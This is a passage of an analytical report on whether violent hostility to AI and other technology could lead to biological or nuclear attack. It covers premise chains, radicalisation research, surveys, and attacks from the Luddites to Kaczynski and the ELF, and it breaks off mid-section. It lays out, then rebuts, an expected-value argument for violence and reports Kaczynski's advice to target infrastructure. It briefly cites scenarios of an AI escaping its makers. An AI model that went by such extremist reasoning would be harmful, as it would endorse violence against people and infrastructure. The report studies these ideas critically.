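# Violent opposition to advanced technology and the risk of biological or nuclear weapons use

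## The claim and the terms it uses

Some people, movements and governments regard an advanced technology, today most often artificial intelligence (AI), as a threat to their faith, nation, livelihood or survival. Nearly all of the opposition is peaceful, but some is violent. Since at least 1989, a few writers have warned that such hostility could end in mass killing. This report is about the more specific claim that it could lead to the use of a biological or nuclear weapon, either by a group that wants to halt or destroy technological society or by a state that wants to stop a rival. That claim combines several assertions, some close to certain and others close to guesswork.

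### Two chains of premises

For a group to end up using such a weapon, four things have to hold:

- **G1.** A technological transition creates hostility.
- **G2.** Some of the hostile turn violent.
- **G3.** Some of the violent want mass death or the collapse of society.
- **G4.** Some of those can obtain the means.

For a state (N for nation), there are three:

- **N1.** A government fears a rival's technology.
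- **N2.** It judges force better than waiting.
- **N3.** The conflict reaches nuclear or biological weapons.

A *technological transition* is a change in technology large enough to alter who has work, power or authority across a society. The mechanisation of textile work was one, and AI looks likely to be another.

The chain for states has no premise about obtaining weapons, because nuclear-armed governments already have them. It also doesn't require any government to want mass death, since a limited attack can escalate further than either side intended. So evidence about either terrorists or states is of rather little use for judging the other.

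G1 is the easiest premise to support and probably the easiest to overinterpret. The National (2025) reported a Pew Research Center survey in which 17 percent of the American public and 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years. When asked about its effect on how people do their jobs, 23 percent of the public and 73 percent of experts expected a positive one. But someone who doubts that AI will do much good is not necessarily hostile to it, and a hostile person has many nonviolent ways to oppose it. *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), a paper on how to secure a lasting ban on advanced AI research, proposes to use the unrest that rapid job losses would cause by mobilising labour movements around the world. In that scenario, G1 is true on a huge scale and G2 is not involved.

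N2 already has advocates outside government. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call building superhuman AI "global suicide" and accept that stopping a state that pressed ahead might take military force.

### How the steps multiply

Each premise in the group chain presupposes the ones before it. The probability of the whole is therefore a product:

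P(all four) = P(G1) × P(G2 | G1) × P(G3 | G1, G2) × P(G4 | G1, G2, G3)

The upright bar means "given that". The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose over some decade there is a 0.9 chance that a transition creates widespread hostility, a 0.8 chance that some hostile people then turn violent, a 0.1 chance that at least one violent group wants mass death, and a 0.01 chance that such a group obtains a working weapon.

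| Invented case | Product | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.00072 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Same, but G1 is certain (1.0) | 0.0008 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Same as the top row, but G4 is ten times likelier (0.1) | 0.0072 | 1 in 140 |
| Same as the top row, but G4 is ten times less likely (0.001) | 0.000072 | 1 in 14,000 |

Complete certainty about G1 would change the answer by a ninth, whereas if G4 could be ten times higher or lower than estimated, the answer could fall anywhere in a hundredfold range. The result is therefore only as reliable as its least well-supported estimate. More polling on how people feel about AI would not correct a bad estimate of who can make a pathogen.

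The conditions behind the bar are easy to forget when estimating G4. The estimate should be based on how many of the people who already want mass death could make a biological weapon, rather than how many people in the world could. Those who want mass death may be worse than average at holding down a laboratory job or keeping collaborators. With AI, the technology that provokes the hostility might also help hostile people build the weapon. If so, G4 is most likely in the same scenarios where G1 is most true, and multiplying four separately estimated averages will give too low a figure.

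"Some" can also mean one person, so a very large hostile public matters even if almost everyone in it is peaceful. The product covers only one route to catastrophe. For example, a group that wanted a small outbreak and lost control of it would cause a catastrophe without satisfying G3.

The probability of the state chain is also the product of the probabilities of its steps, but these are harder to estimate. There are few governments to observe, and a handful of leaders in a crisis is too small a sample to give even a rough frequency.

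### Terms

*Anti-technology extremism* is the view that technology as a system must be destroyed, by violence if needed. The terrorism scholar Mauro Lubrano, introducing his book on the subject, *Stop the Machines* (2025), suggested that an uprising against the machines might come before any uprising led by them. The term excludes lawful criticism and campaigns for regulation. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same distinction and treats the campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern. It also describes a harder case, a movement named Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means. The movement falls outside the definition because of its methods, although it shares the extremists' goal.

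*Eco-extremism* is a current whose adherents attack people and technology in the name of wild nature and often hold humanity itself in contempt. That contempt matters for G3 because a person can want to get rid of machines and still want people to live. *Accelerationism* is the strategy of hastening the collapse of the present order through violence or sabotage. People with quite different aims have adopted it. Some technology enthusiasts also use the word for their wish to see AI built faster, but this report does not use it in that sense. *Fundamentalism* is a religious movement's insistence on the strict, literal authority of its founding texts or teachings, against modern revision. This definition does not imply violence, or even a dislike of machines.

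*CBRN weapons* are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The term groups together weapons of very different difficulty and effect, and the two chains concern only biological and nuclear weapons. *Bioterrorism* means terrorist acts that use disease-causing organisms or toxins made by living things. It includes both mailing a poisoned letter and releasing a contagious virus, though only the virus can spread from one victim to the next.

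*Uplift* is how much a tool, such as an AI model, increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what they could do without it. A chatbot that repeats information available in any library may provide very little uplift, even if its answers are alarming. A novice who gets a large uplift may still be far from having a weapon.

A state wages a *preventive war* to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. It launches a *pre-emptive strike* when it believes the rival is about to attack. Politicians blur the two, often because pre-emption is easier to justify. An attack on a rival's AI laboratory to keep the rival from gaining a lead would be preventive.

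*Securitisation* means treating a political or social dispute as a security threat, which opens it to policing and surveillance. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that treating the wider opposition to data centres as extremist would put peaceful campaigners under suspicion and make the few people preparing violence harder to find. It also relays a warning from the journal *CTC Sentinel* that campaigners may turn to violence if they conclude that they cannot protest peacefully. So a clumsy response to G1 could raise the probability of G2. Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) raises the same danger.

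### Opposing a technology, misusing it, and fighting it with another

People who worry about AI and terrorism often misunderstand each other because they have different acts in mind. A resident who campaigns against a data centre opposes a technology. A jihadist who has a chatbot write his recruitment posts is misusing a technology, and may have no objection to it. Someone who released a pathogen to bring down the computer industry would be using one technology to oppose another.

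The group chain is about that last person. Counter-terrorism specialists have mostly studied the jihadist. The Counter Extremism Project observes that their debates on AI have concentrated on propaganda, evasion of moderation and help with planning attacks, and much less on AI as a target. Findings about misuse bear on G4 because a tool that helps one kind of attacker may help another, but they cannot show that opponents of technology want to kill on a large scale. The categories can also overlap, since an opponent of AI who used an AI model to design a weapon would fit all of them.

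### Early statements of the worry

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who spent the 1990s in Japan trying to build an "artificial brain", wrote the earliest of these texts in May 1989. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he argued that machines vastly more intelligent than people, which he named artilects, would divide humanity into those who wanted to build them (Cosmists) and those who refused (Terras, later Terrans). He predicted a bitter conflict "on a planetary and military scale". He also thought that military powers would feel unable to stop building artilects, for fear that the other side would make smarter "soldier robots". This second prediction is in some tension with N2, because a government that fears a rival's machines may build its own.

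By the time he wrote *The Artilect War* (2001), de Garis considered a major war "almost certain" in the second half of the century. His later conference paper, also cited as *The Artilect War*, sets out how he expected it to come about. Household robots get smarter each year, the public becomes afraid, and political parties form around the question. Assassins then kill the heads of brain-building companies, and saboteurs burn robot factories. Finally the Terrans, afraid that the machines will soon be too strong to resist, seize a world government and begin to exterminate the Cosmists, who have also been arming. De Garis describes the Terrans' attack as a "first strike", which is preventive in the terms defined above because the artilects are not about to attack anyone.

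The early stages of this escalation no longer seem far-fetched, since in April 2026 US prosecutors charged a man over an alleged petrol-bomb attack on the home of an AI company's chief executive. There is much less evidence for the later stages. De Garis gets his death toll of billions by drawing a curve through the deaths in the Napoleonic wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million), then extending it to the late 21st century. But these are three of the largest wars of the period, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. A trend in the size of wars is also no evidence that this particular dispute would start one. De Garis doesn't mention nuclear or biological weapons, only "late 21st century weapons".

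De Garis's other evidence is a show of hands at his lectures. He had expected about 10% of the audience to favor building artilects and 90% to oppose it, but they split roughly evenly. These votes don't show that people would kill over the issue. De Garis said he was privately a Cosmist and publicly a Terran, and he responded to this contradiction by writing a book.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, approached the subject through the weapons. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) describes reading a passage arguing that people would drift into such dependence on machines that they could no longer switch them off. He then discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy condemned the killings as murderous but still found "some merit in the reasoning", separating the argument from the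 violence done in its name.

Later in the essay, Joy recalls a novel in which a molecular biologist releases a plague to avenge his murdered family, and adds that we are "lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist". The remark imagines Kaczynski with the same motive but different skills, so it is about G4. Joy noted that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. He worried that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups do comparable harm with knowledge alone, and that the products of these technologies could copy themselves. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He did not argue for G3. Kaczynski wanted the industrial system gone, but that doesn't establish whether he would have wanted a plague.

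Joy's remedy was peaceful. He wanted societies to give up the most dangerous research voluntarily, as the United States had given up biological weapons. In a reply, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled the 1950s, when, by their account, enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. They had a point about forecasting. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build objects molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody had built one by 2020. His worry about biology does not depend on that forecast, and should be judged on the evidence about G4.

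In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger set out to list every way AI could lead to global catastrophe. They sort several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the disaster, but they have no category for states or groups that oppose AI. Their heading "human terror" covers hackers and states that make AI weapons, along with "existential terrorists" such as members of a doomsday cult. Their bioterrorist uses AI to pick out dangerous genomes, which is misuse of AI rather than opposition to it. They come closest to the state chain in a passage on an AI that has escaped its makers. They expect people to try everything to stop it, from shutting down the internet to nuclear strikes, but the target is the AI and not a rival government. They mention fear of AI as a danger once,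 and the danger is indirect. They argue that if this fear delays a system able to control other technologies, engineered pandemics become harder to prevent.

Turchin and Denkenberger came closer to the claim in a 2019 paper with a third author, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. The paper lists conceivable ways to reach a world without AI. One is to destroy the capability to produce it anywhere, and the entries under that heading include "War", "Luddism" and "Staging small catastrophe". The paper is more skeptical than Joy about G4, noting that biological weapons are harder to develop and deploy than films suggest and would probably kill the terrorists first.

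## How opposition to a technology becomes violence

There is no longer much doubt about G2, the premise that some hostile people turn violent. It is harder to establish how this happens and to how many people. Any theory of the process has to explain both why a few people attack and why the enormous number who share their complaints never hurt anyone. Scholars of terrorism have so far done better at explaining why some people attack than why most don't.

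### What people hold against a technology

Lubrano finds three recurring dimensions of grievance in resistance to technology since the Industrial Revolution. The *material* dimension concerns work and income. The Luddites, skilled English textile workers of the 1810s, smashed machines that were undercutting their trade. The *ontological* dimension concerns people's sense of who they are and their ties to each other and to nature. The neo-Luddites of the 1980s warned about what technology was doing to human relationships, a worry that even someone with a secure job can share. The *existential* dimension concerns the survival of humanity, and includes the fear that a superhuman AI will kill everyone.

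According to Lubrano, the most violent current comes out of the existential dimension. People in this current have given up on regulation and want techno-industrial society to collapse. They see modern technology as a single "megamachine" with human beings among its parts. A law against a particular loom or chatbot would satisfy someone who objects only to that machine, but for believers in the megamachine it changes only one part, so they see nothing to negotiate about. Lubrano traces the idea through insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism (whose adherents think technology cuts a race off from its land), three milieus that would normally be hostile to one another. He still considers the whole current a fringe. Jordyn Abrams, a researcher on extremism, writes in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) that anti-technology themes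 are often only an undercurrent in movements with other final aims.

Russell Lundberg, a professor of security studies, argues in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* that anger over a lost job or a spoiled neighbourhood has "a natural ceiling" because the angry person wants something concrete and might get it. He sees no such limit when people believe a technology threatens humanity. His example is Kaczynski, who had no known personal stake.

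Lundberg is probably right about Kaczynski, but he groups Kaczynski with a rather different kind of person. Kaczynski wanted industrial society gone, and no government could have offered him that. Someone who fears extinction from AI may want a treaty that bans one line of research. That is a very large demand, but governments could meet it, and the person would then have no reason to attack anybody. So whether a grievance has a ceiling depends on whether the aggrieved person can imagine a settlement, as well as on the size of the feared harm.

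### Veilleux-Lepage's framework

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorist innovation at the Royal Military College of Canada, told The National (2026) that the threat of mass unemployment and the way technology executives talk leave some people feeling isolated and without any recourse except violence. He had set out a related theory in April 2026, which starts from Lubrano's dimensions but applies them only to AI. He expects the resulting grievances to spread well beyond Lubrano's three milieus, often to people who belong to no movement.

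He sorts the grievances into three domains:

- **Economic order.** Some people bear the costs of AI while others collect the gains. The costs include lost jobs, and also the electricity and water that data centres take from the places that host them.
- **State and institutional power.** Governments either fail to control AI or use it against people, for instance in predictive policing and in automated decisions on welfare benefits.
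- **Social and personal fabric.** AI wears away communities and identities, and sometimes injures a particular person. The aggrieved may then be a parent or partner rather than the victim.

The domains overlap in practice. A worker replaced by a machine loses both a wage and the recognition that the skill used to bring. Veilleux-Lepage cites the political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, who found that a sense of declining social status predicts support for the radical right better than material position. He also cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which AI had a net favourability of −44 among people aged 18 to 34 and +2 among men over 50. He interprets the gap as a sign that feelings about AI follow exposure to job loss, although young people may dislike AI for other reasons.

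He places the fear of extinction in the domain of state and institutional power because the harm has not yet happened, and what fearful people object to today is governments letting the race continue. The grievance therefore depends on believing both that the threat is real and that no legitimate body will stop it. Without either belief, most of the motive disappears.

The next step in Veilleux-Lepage's account is the *accountability gap*, in which people suffer real harm that no identifiable person decided on. An automated system takes over a job, but no executive singled out the worker who held it. An algorithm refuses a benefits claim because of design choices that engineers made months earlier, knowing nothing about the claimant. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people then blame whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a councillor who voted for a data centre,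 or the data centre itself. Without these substitutes, the gap might be expected to produce resignation, since research on political violence suggests that discontented people mobilise more readily when they can name a culprit. When the most prominent targets get bodyguards, he expects attackers to move on to people without any.

The mechanism is plausible, and the burning of British phone masts in 2020 over a false link between 5G and Covid-19 fits it. His claim that the gap sets AI apart from earlier technologies is more doubtful. A weaver in 1811 could not have named the person who decided that cloth should be cheaper, and large bureaucracies caused harm with no obvious person responsible long before anyone automated them. AI companies also have unusually famous leaders, several of whom have publicly predicted that their products will eliminate jobs. People angry about job losses, at least,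 can therefore find someone to blame without much difficulty.

The last element is the *tempo problem*. Societies have usually absorbed disruptive technologies through slow institutions such as labour law, retraining, professional licensing and the courts. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, whereas electricity took decades to reach American homes. If a technology changes people's lives faster than institutions can respond, more people are harmed with no legitimate way to seek redress. Veilleux-Lepage thinks speed can lead to violence indirectly, by making people believe that lawful channels have closed. He regards this belief as the most consistent precondition for escalation. The usual precedent is the Luddites, who, according to the Lowy Institute, first sought negotiation and regulation. Some of them turned to machine-breaking only after these efforts repeatedly failed.

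Survey research gives some support to the point about closed channels. PsyPost describes a study in which angrier people were more likely to endorse undemocratic practices and political violence if they also believed that public officials did not care what they thought. But alienation doesn't always increase support for violence. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises a survey in four European countries. People who felt that society shut their group out were more supportive of political violence, and their attitudes to politics could either strengthen or weaken that link.

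Some people simply withdraw. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) reports research from Munich and Vienna showing that the more people see AI as replacing human labour, the less satisfied they are with democracy and the less they take part in political debate about the technology, even though AI had so far had only a limited effect on the job market. This fits the framework awkwardly, because Veilleux-Lepage would predict the falling trust in democracy, but these people responded by going quiet. Their withdrawal could be a stage on the way to something worse, or nearly all of them could go no further.

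Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that he built his theory from historical analogies and early cases, mostly in North America and Western Europe, and that he hasn't tested it against a dataset. He doesn't claim to predict how much violence will occur.

### From "this will kill everyone" to "almost any act"

The fear of extinction needs separate treatment because it comes with an argument attached. When someone sincerely believes a technology will end the species, Lundberg writes, "almost any act can seem justified". He is describing a psychological slide, but the slide has a logical form, and the argument is easier to test with its premises laid out:

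- **E1.** If development continues, AI will kill everyone.
- **E2.** Preventing the death of everyone outweighs almost any harm done to prevent it.
- **E3.** This violent act would help to prevent it.
- **E4.** Nothing lawful would prevent it in time.

If all four are true, the violent act looks permissible and perhaps obligatory. E1 gets most of the public attention, and people who worry about radicalisation often want to weaken it. In July 2026 Abrams urged AI leaders to be open about the risks of their technology but to avoid "doomerism", because she thinks the increasingly dangerous narrative around AI is partly responsible for the violence. If the danger is real, this advice may discourage people from describing it honestly, since an honest description may sound like doom.

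E1 also bears less weight than it seems to. Hardly anyone can be certain of a forecast like this, and the man whom prosecutors charged over the attack on Sam Altman's home had himself written only that the race was "likely" to lead to extinction. But the argument can do without certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act kills ten people and lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

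8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

If attackers believe a technology could kill everyone, weighing the expected lives saved against the lives taken puts no limit on the violence they can justify to themselves. By this calculation, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs any ordinary crime, including killing a thousand people.

One response is to reject E2. Many people hold that it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save a larger number, so they would not weigh the lives lost against the lives saved. But many philosophers who accept that rule allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe, and human extinction is about the clearest example of one. They would need to find a fault in another part of the argument.

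The obvious weak point is E3, as the same arithmetic shows. If the act *raises* the probability of extinction by one in a million, it causes 8,000 expected deaths on top of the ten. An attack could do that by discrediting the campaign for a ban, pushing developers into greater secrecy, or handing the lead to a less careful company. Nobody can measure a change that small, and in this case nobody can be confident whether the attack would raise or lower the probability. Raising the stakes doesn't help, since it increases the expected harm from a mistake as much as the expected benefit from a success.

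Violent opposition sometimes works. Economic historians have found that English farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 delayed the machines' spread in the affected counties, and animal-rights extremists drove some researchers out of their field. But the labourers needed only to keep a machine out of their own county for some years. If E1 is true, preventing extinction requires stopping every capable developer in every country and keeping them stopped. A fire at one laboratory falls far short of that, and its owner can rebuild.

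The facts are most mixed on premise E4. Lundberg cites New York's taxi and rideshare drivers, who faced displacement by driverless cars, as an example of people with a working channel. Their 28,000-member union pressed the state until it withdrew a robotaxi proposal, and the city let a testing permit lapse. Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centres, counted $98 billion worth of projects that were blocked or delayed between March and June 2025.

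The journalist Brian Merchant has documented how OpenAI joined a lobbying campaign for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Tech Policy Press points to technology leaders' closeness to the American government, noting that several of them accompanied President Trump to China in May 2026. A person who concludes that the industry has captured the regulators therefore has some evidence. But E4 requires that no lawful effort, anywhere, could succeed in the time left, and someone who is unsure how much time is left cannot know that.

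The campaigners who believe E1 most firmly don't conclude that violence is justified. Yudkowsky and Soares are about as close to certain as anyone, and they propose an international ban enforced by governments. Yudkowsky has publicly rejected violence by individuals since at least 2023, and Pause AI requires its protesters to be peaceful. They have a practical reason to reject violence as well as a moral one. If only a worldwide agreement can stop the danger, the campaign needs the support of voters, officials and foreign governments, and a killing in its name would drive them away.

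This reply is good, but it may not persuade everyone. To the extent that it depends on what would work, it is weaker for listeners who have less hope that governments will act. Veilleux-Lepage observes that a would-be attacker needn't distort the public discussion of AI safety, in which people already describe the harm, assign responsibility for it and admit that governance is failing. The attacker adds only E4. A flat moral refusal to kill is more reliable here because it doesn't depend on a forecast about treaties.

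The behavior of believers is also evidence of whether belief leads to violence. Several senior people have resigned from leading AI laboratories over safety or existential concerns. They had the technical knowledge and access to do real damage, and some presumably thought the stakes could hardly be higher. Veilleux-Lepage, who treats disenchanted insiders as a future threat, found no documented case of one committing or even planning political violence.

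### Why so few attack

The most serious objection to any theory of this kind comes from base rates, because fear of AI is now common. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025) found that 49.2 percent of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work, compared with 41.2 percent who were as afraid of becoming seriously ill. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. A month later, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) described a survey in which fear of AI outranked fear of loved ones dying.

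Veilleux-Lepage himself raises the objection that if mass grievance produced violence, there should be mass violence. Hundreds of millions of people live with the anxieties he describes, but when he wrote, fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on a grievance about AI.

The United States has about 270 million adults. If half of them had a serious grievance about AI, and ten of those people committed an attack over it in a given year, the rate would be 1 attacker per 13.5 million people with the grievance. An investigator who treated the grievance as a warning sign would be wrong about almost everyone who held it.

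Veilleux-Lepage argues that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. Grievance creates what he calls the ground-floor conditions, and other processes then act on a small number of people. The phrase comes from the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam, who pictured the path to terrorism as a staircase. Nearly everyone stays on the ground floor, where people judge whether they are treated fairly. Those who climb see fewer options at each level, and the very few who reach the top see only violence. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish radicalisation of opinion from radicalisation of action. People can hold extreme views for life without acting on them, and people can join in violence for a friend's sake or for excitement without holding strong views.

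The reply rescues the theory from contradiction, but at a price. If every attacker has the grievance, then

P(attack | grievance) = P(attack) ÷ P(grievance).

A necessary condition for attacking is informative only if it is rare. If half the population meets the condition, the estimated chance that someone who meets it will attack only doubles, from 1 in 27 million to 1 in 13.5 million. A condition met by one adult in a thousand would raise the estimate a thousandfold, but still only to about 1 in 27,000.

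The claim is also close to a tautology, because an attack over a grievance about AI requires a grievance about AI. The substantive parts of the framework describe who moves toward violence: people who believe every channel for their grievance has closed, who have found a visible culprit, or who have lost the ties that would have held them back. Veilleux-Lepage thinks the value of his framework lies in showing where these conditions are most concentrated. To confirm that, researchers would have to compare attackers with similar people who didn't attack, but there are too few attackers for much of a comparison.

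### What surveys of support for violence measure

Because there are few attackers to study, researchers have instead asked the public about violence. The most relevant result is a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults, which GNET attributes to a 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*.

This is some evidence for the step from G1 to G2, since it connects fear of technology with approval of violence in the same people. But "robust" in such work normally means that an association survives changes to the statistical analysis, not that it is large. Suppose 10 percent of the least fearful people and 15 percent of the most fearful supported violence (again, invented figures). That gap could be robust even though 85 percent of the most fearful didn't support violence. The association also doesn't establish that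 fear leads people to approve of violence. The influence could run the other way, or people who distrust institutions generally may be both more afraid of technology and readier to approve of violence.

Approving of violence is very different from committing it. The best figures on this come from *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (Pear, 2026), which analyses a nationally representative survey of 8,620 American adults from mid-May to early June 2022. Between about a quarter and a half of respondents, depending on their party and how strongly they identified with it, thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 specific political objectives. Fewer than 3 percent were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone themselves for a political purpose.

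Even 3 percent is far too high as an estimate of how many people will act. It would amount to some eight million adults, and the country has nowhere near that many political attackers. People can say yes in a questionnaire without effort or risk, but an attack takes planning and nerve, and usually ends in prison or death for the attacker.

Some of the apparent support for violence also comes from people misunderstanding the survey question. Researchers at Ohio State University had an AI interviewer ask people to explain their answers, and found that many had taken "use of force" to mean legal action, the removal of a president or a non-violent use of the military. People who do understand the question may be expressing anger more than a belief. In a December 2024 Emerson College poll, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing of a health-insurance executive at least somewhat acceptable.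 That share represents millions of people, almost none of whom have gone on to attempt a murder.

People who support political violence differ from those who commit it, so a survey can identify a receptive audience and still be a poor guide to who will become violent. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence*, a reanalysis of research from 1995 to 2025, found little evidence that gender predicts support for violence, unlike studies of who commits it. Young adults were the most likely to support it in many recent surveys. In two experiments, one in the United States and one in India, they were also by far the most responsive to messages meant to lower support and to those meant to raise it.

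Trends in 2026 also show that a more frightened public is not necessarily a more violent one. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reported that American support for political violence fell before the midterm elections, as did people's willingness to do physical harm themselves. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* fact sheet lists a preprint with the same finding for the middle of the year. Opinion on AI was souring over the same period. These trends don't refute the association in *Terrorism and Political Violence*, because the most fearful people could still be the most supportive of violence while support falls among everyone.

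## Attacks on technology and its makers, from the Luddites to 2026

Past attacks show what the few people who act have been willing and able to do, which surveys of approval for violence don't measure. In the main cases, which span more than two centuries, attackers smashed and burned property and committed a small number of murders. None used a biological or nuclear weapon. The record is patchy, and for several of the killings usually included, the main evidence is that a group boasted of them.

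### Machine-breakers in England

The Luddite attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. Framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated frames, were angry at employers who had cut their rates and flooded the market with cheap, badly made goods. They smashed these employers' frames with sledgehammers and often left fairer employers' frames alone. Within a year they had destroyed about 1,000 frames, and machine-breaking was spreading to the wool finishers of Yorkshire and the cotton weavers of Lancashire.

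Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in March 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops into the affected counties. On 11 April more than a hundred men attacked a fortified mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, and the defenders mortally wounded two of them. Seventeen days later gunmen ambushed and killed William Horsfall, a mill owner who had been loudly contemptuous of the Luddites, as he rode home from market. On the open road he was a much easier target than a defended mill. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged three men for the murder and 14 for other Luddite offences.

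The Swing Riots began in Kent in August 1830. Threshing by hand had given farm labourers work through the winter, and threshing machines were taking it away. The labourers broke the machines, burned hayricks and barns, and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in their history *Captain Swing* (1969), counted 387 broken threshing machines. The rioters killed nobody. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported 481 to Australia.

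The Luddites and the Swing rioters were fighting over work and wages. They wanted particular employers to stop using particular machines, or to pay better, and they killed far fewer people than the state killed in suppressing them. Some modern attackers claim the Luddites as ancestors but draw their aims much more from Theodore Kaczynski.

### Kaczynski's bombs and doctrine

Kaczynski was a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 homemade bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The dead were Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop, Thomas Mosser, a public-relations executive, and Gilbert Murray, a timber-industry lobbyist. The injured included a computer scientist and a geneticist. Kaczynski chose most of his targets for what they represented, but his bombs did not always reach the person he intended, and Murray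 died opening a parcel addressed to his predecessor.

Kaczynski attempted one attack on a much larger scale than his others. In November 1979 a bomb he had posted went off in the hold of an American Airlines passenger jet. It burned without destroying the aircraft, and the pilots landed safely with a cabin full of smoke. In a 1995 letter to the *New York Times*, Kaczynski said he had hoped to kill a lot of business people, but was now glad to have failed because some of the passengers would have been innocent. The attempt is evidence for G3, the premise that some of the violent want mass death or collapse, though his later regret is evidence against it. Both are better evidence than Joy's speculation about what Kaczynski might have done as a molecular biologist.

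In 1995 Ted Kaczynski offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his 35,000-word essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The *Washington Post* printed it that September. His brother recognised the ideas and the prose, and FBI agents arrested him in April 1996. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

The essay, usually called his manifesto, contains an argument that can be set out in four steps:

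1. People need what Kaczynski calls the "power process". They have to set themselves goals, work hard for them and reach a fair number of them, with some control over how. Industrial society meets their physical needs in exchange for obedience and leaves them to chase substitutes, such as careers and hobbies.
2. Modern technology is a single system, and nobody can keep the good parts while discarding the bad. Modern medicine, for instance, depends on chemistry, computing and a rich industrial economy.
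3. Reform cannot protect freedom for long. Each new device looks attractive by itself, and then society rearranges itself around the device until refusing it is no longer practical. The car first gave people more freedom to travel. Then cities grew to suit drivers, and many people could no longer get to work without one.
4. The only remedy is therefore to bring down the whole system, everywhere in the world.

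The third step is insightful, and many peaceful critics of technology would accept it. The second is much weaker, because governments have removed leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals from general use without dismantling medicine or anything else. Kaczynski might have replied that such victories are small or won't last. He predicted, for example, that any ethical code restricting genetic engineering would eventually give way. But if every successful reform can be dismissed as trivial or temporary, none could count as evidence against his claim, and readers have little reason to accept it.

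Kaczynski accepted mass death, though it was not his goal. He acknowledged that the world's population could not feed itself without advanced technology, and that many people would die if the system broke down suddenly. He thought the loss of freedom and dignity was worse. He satisfies G3 because it includes people who want society to collapse.

He also wrote that an ordinary essay would have had few readers, and that to make a lasting impression "we've had to kill people". In a later essay, *Hit Where It Hurts* (2002), he told opponents of the system to stop wasting effort on things it could easily replace and to concentrate on its vital organs, among them electricity, communications, computing and biotechnology. Lubrano traces part of the present interest in infrastructure as a target to this idea.

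### The Earth Liberation Front

Activists in Britain founded the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) in 1992, and by the late 1990s small cells in the United States were using its name. It had no membership list or headquarters. Anyone who damaged the property of people who harmed nature could claim the act for the ELF if they had taken every precaution against hurting humans or animals.

Radical environmentalists usually used arson. In October 1998 arsonists caused about $12 million of damage at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, which was expanding into land where activists hoped the lynx would return. On the last day of 1999 others burned offices at Michigan State University over research on genetically modified crops, and in 2001 a cell burned a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because of a scientist's work on poplar trees. In 2003 a fire at an unfinished apartment complex in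 San Diego caused about $50 million of damage.

None of these fires killed anyone. That was partly luck, since firefighters can die in an empty building, but the rule against harming people seems to have influenced which targets the cells chose and when they struck. Most of the targets were not advanced technology. The ELF's campaign in the United States faded after federal agents persuaded a participant to inform on the others and arrested much of the most active cell from December 2005 onwards.

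### Lubrano's three milieus

HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* warns against treating anti-technology extremism as a single ideology. Lubrano's three milieus are a practical way to sort the modern cases because their members differ in their targets and in how they regard other people's lives.

Insurrectionary anarchists reject formal organisations and prefer small cells that attack the state and capitalism without waiting for a mass movement. They see technology mainly as a means of control. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes this as the idea of the "prison-society", in which a technical elite uses machines to build a totalitarian order.

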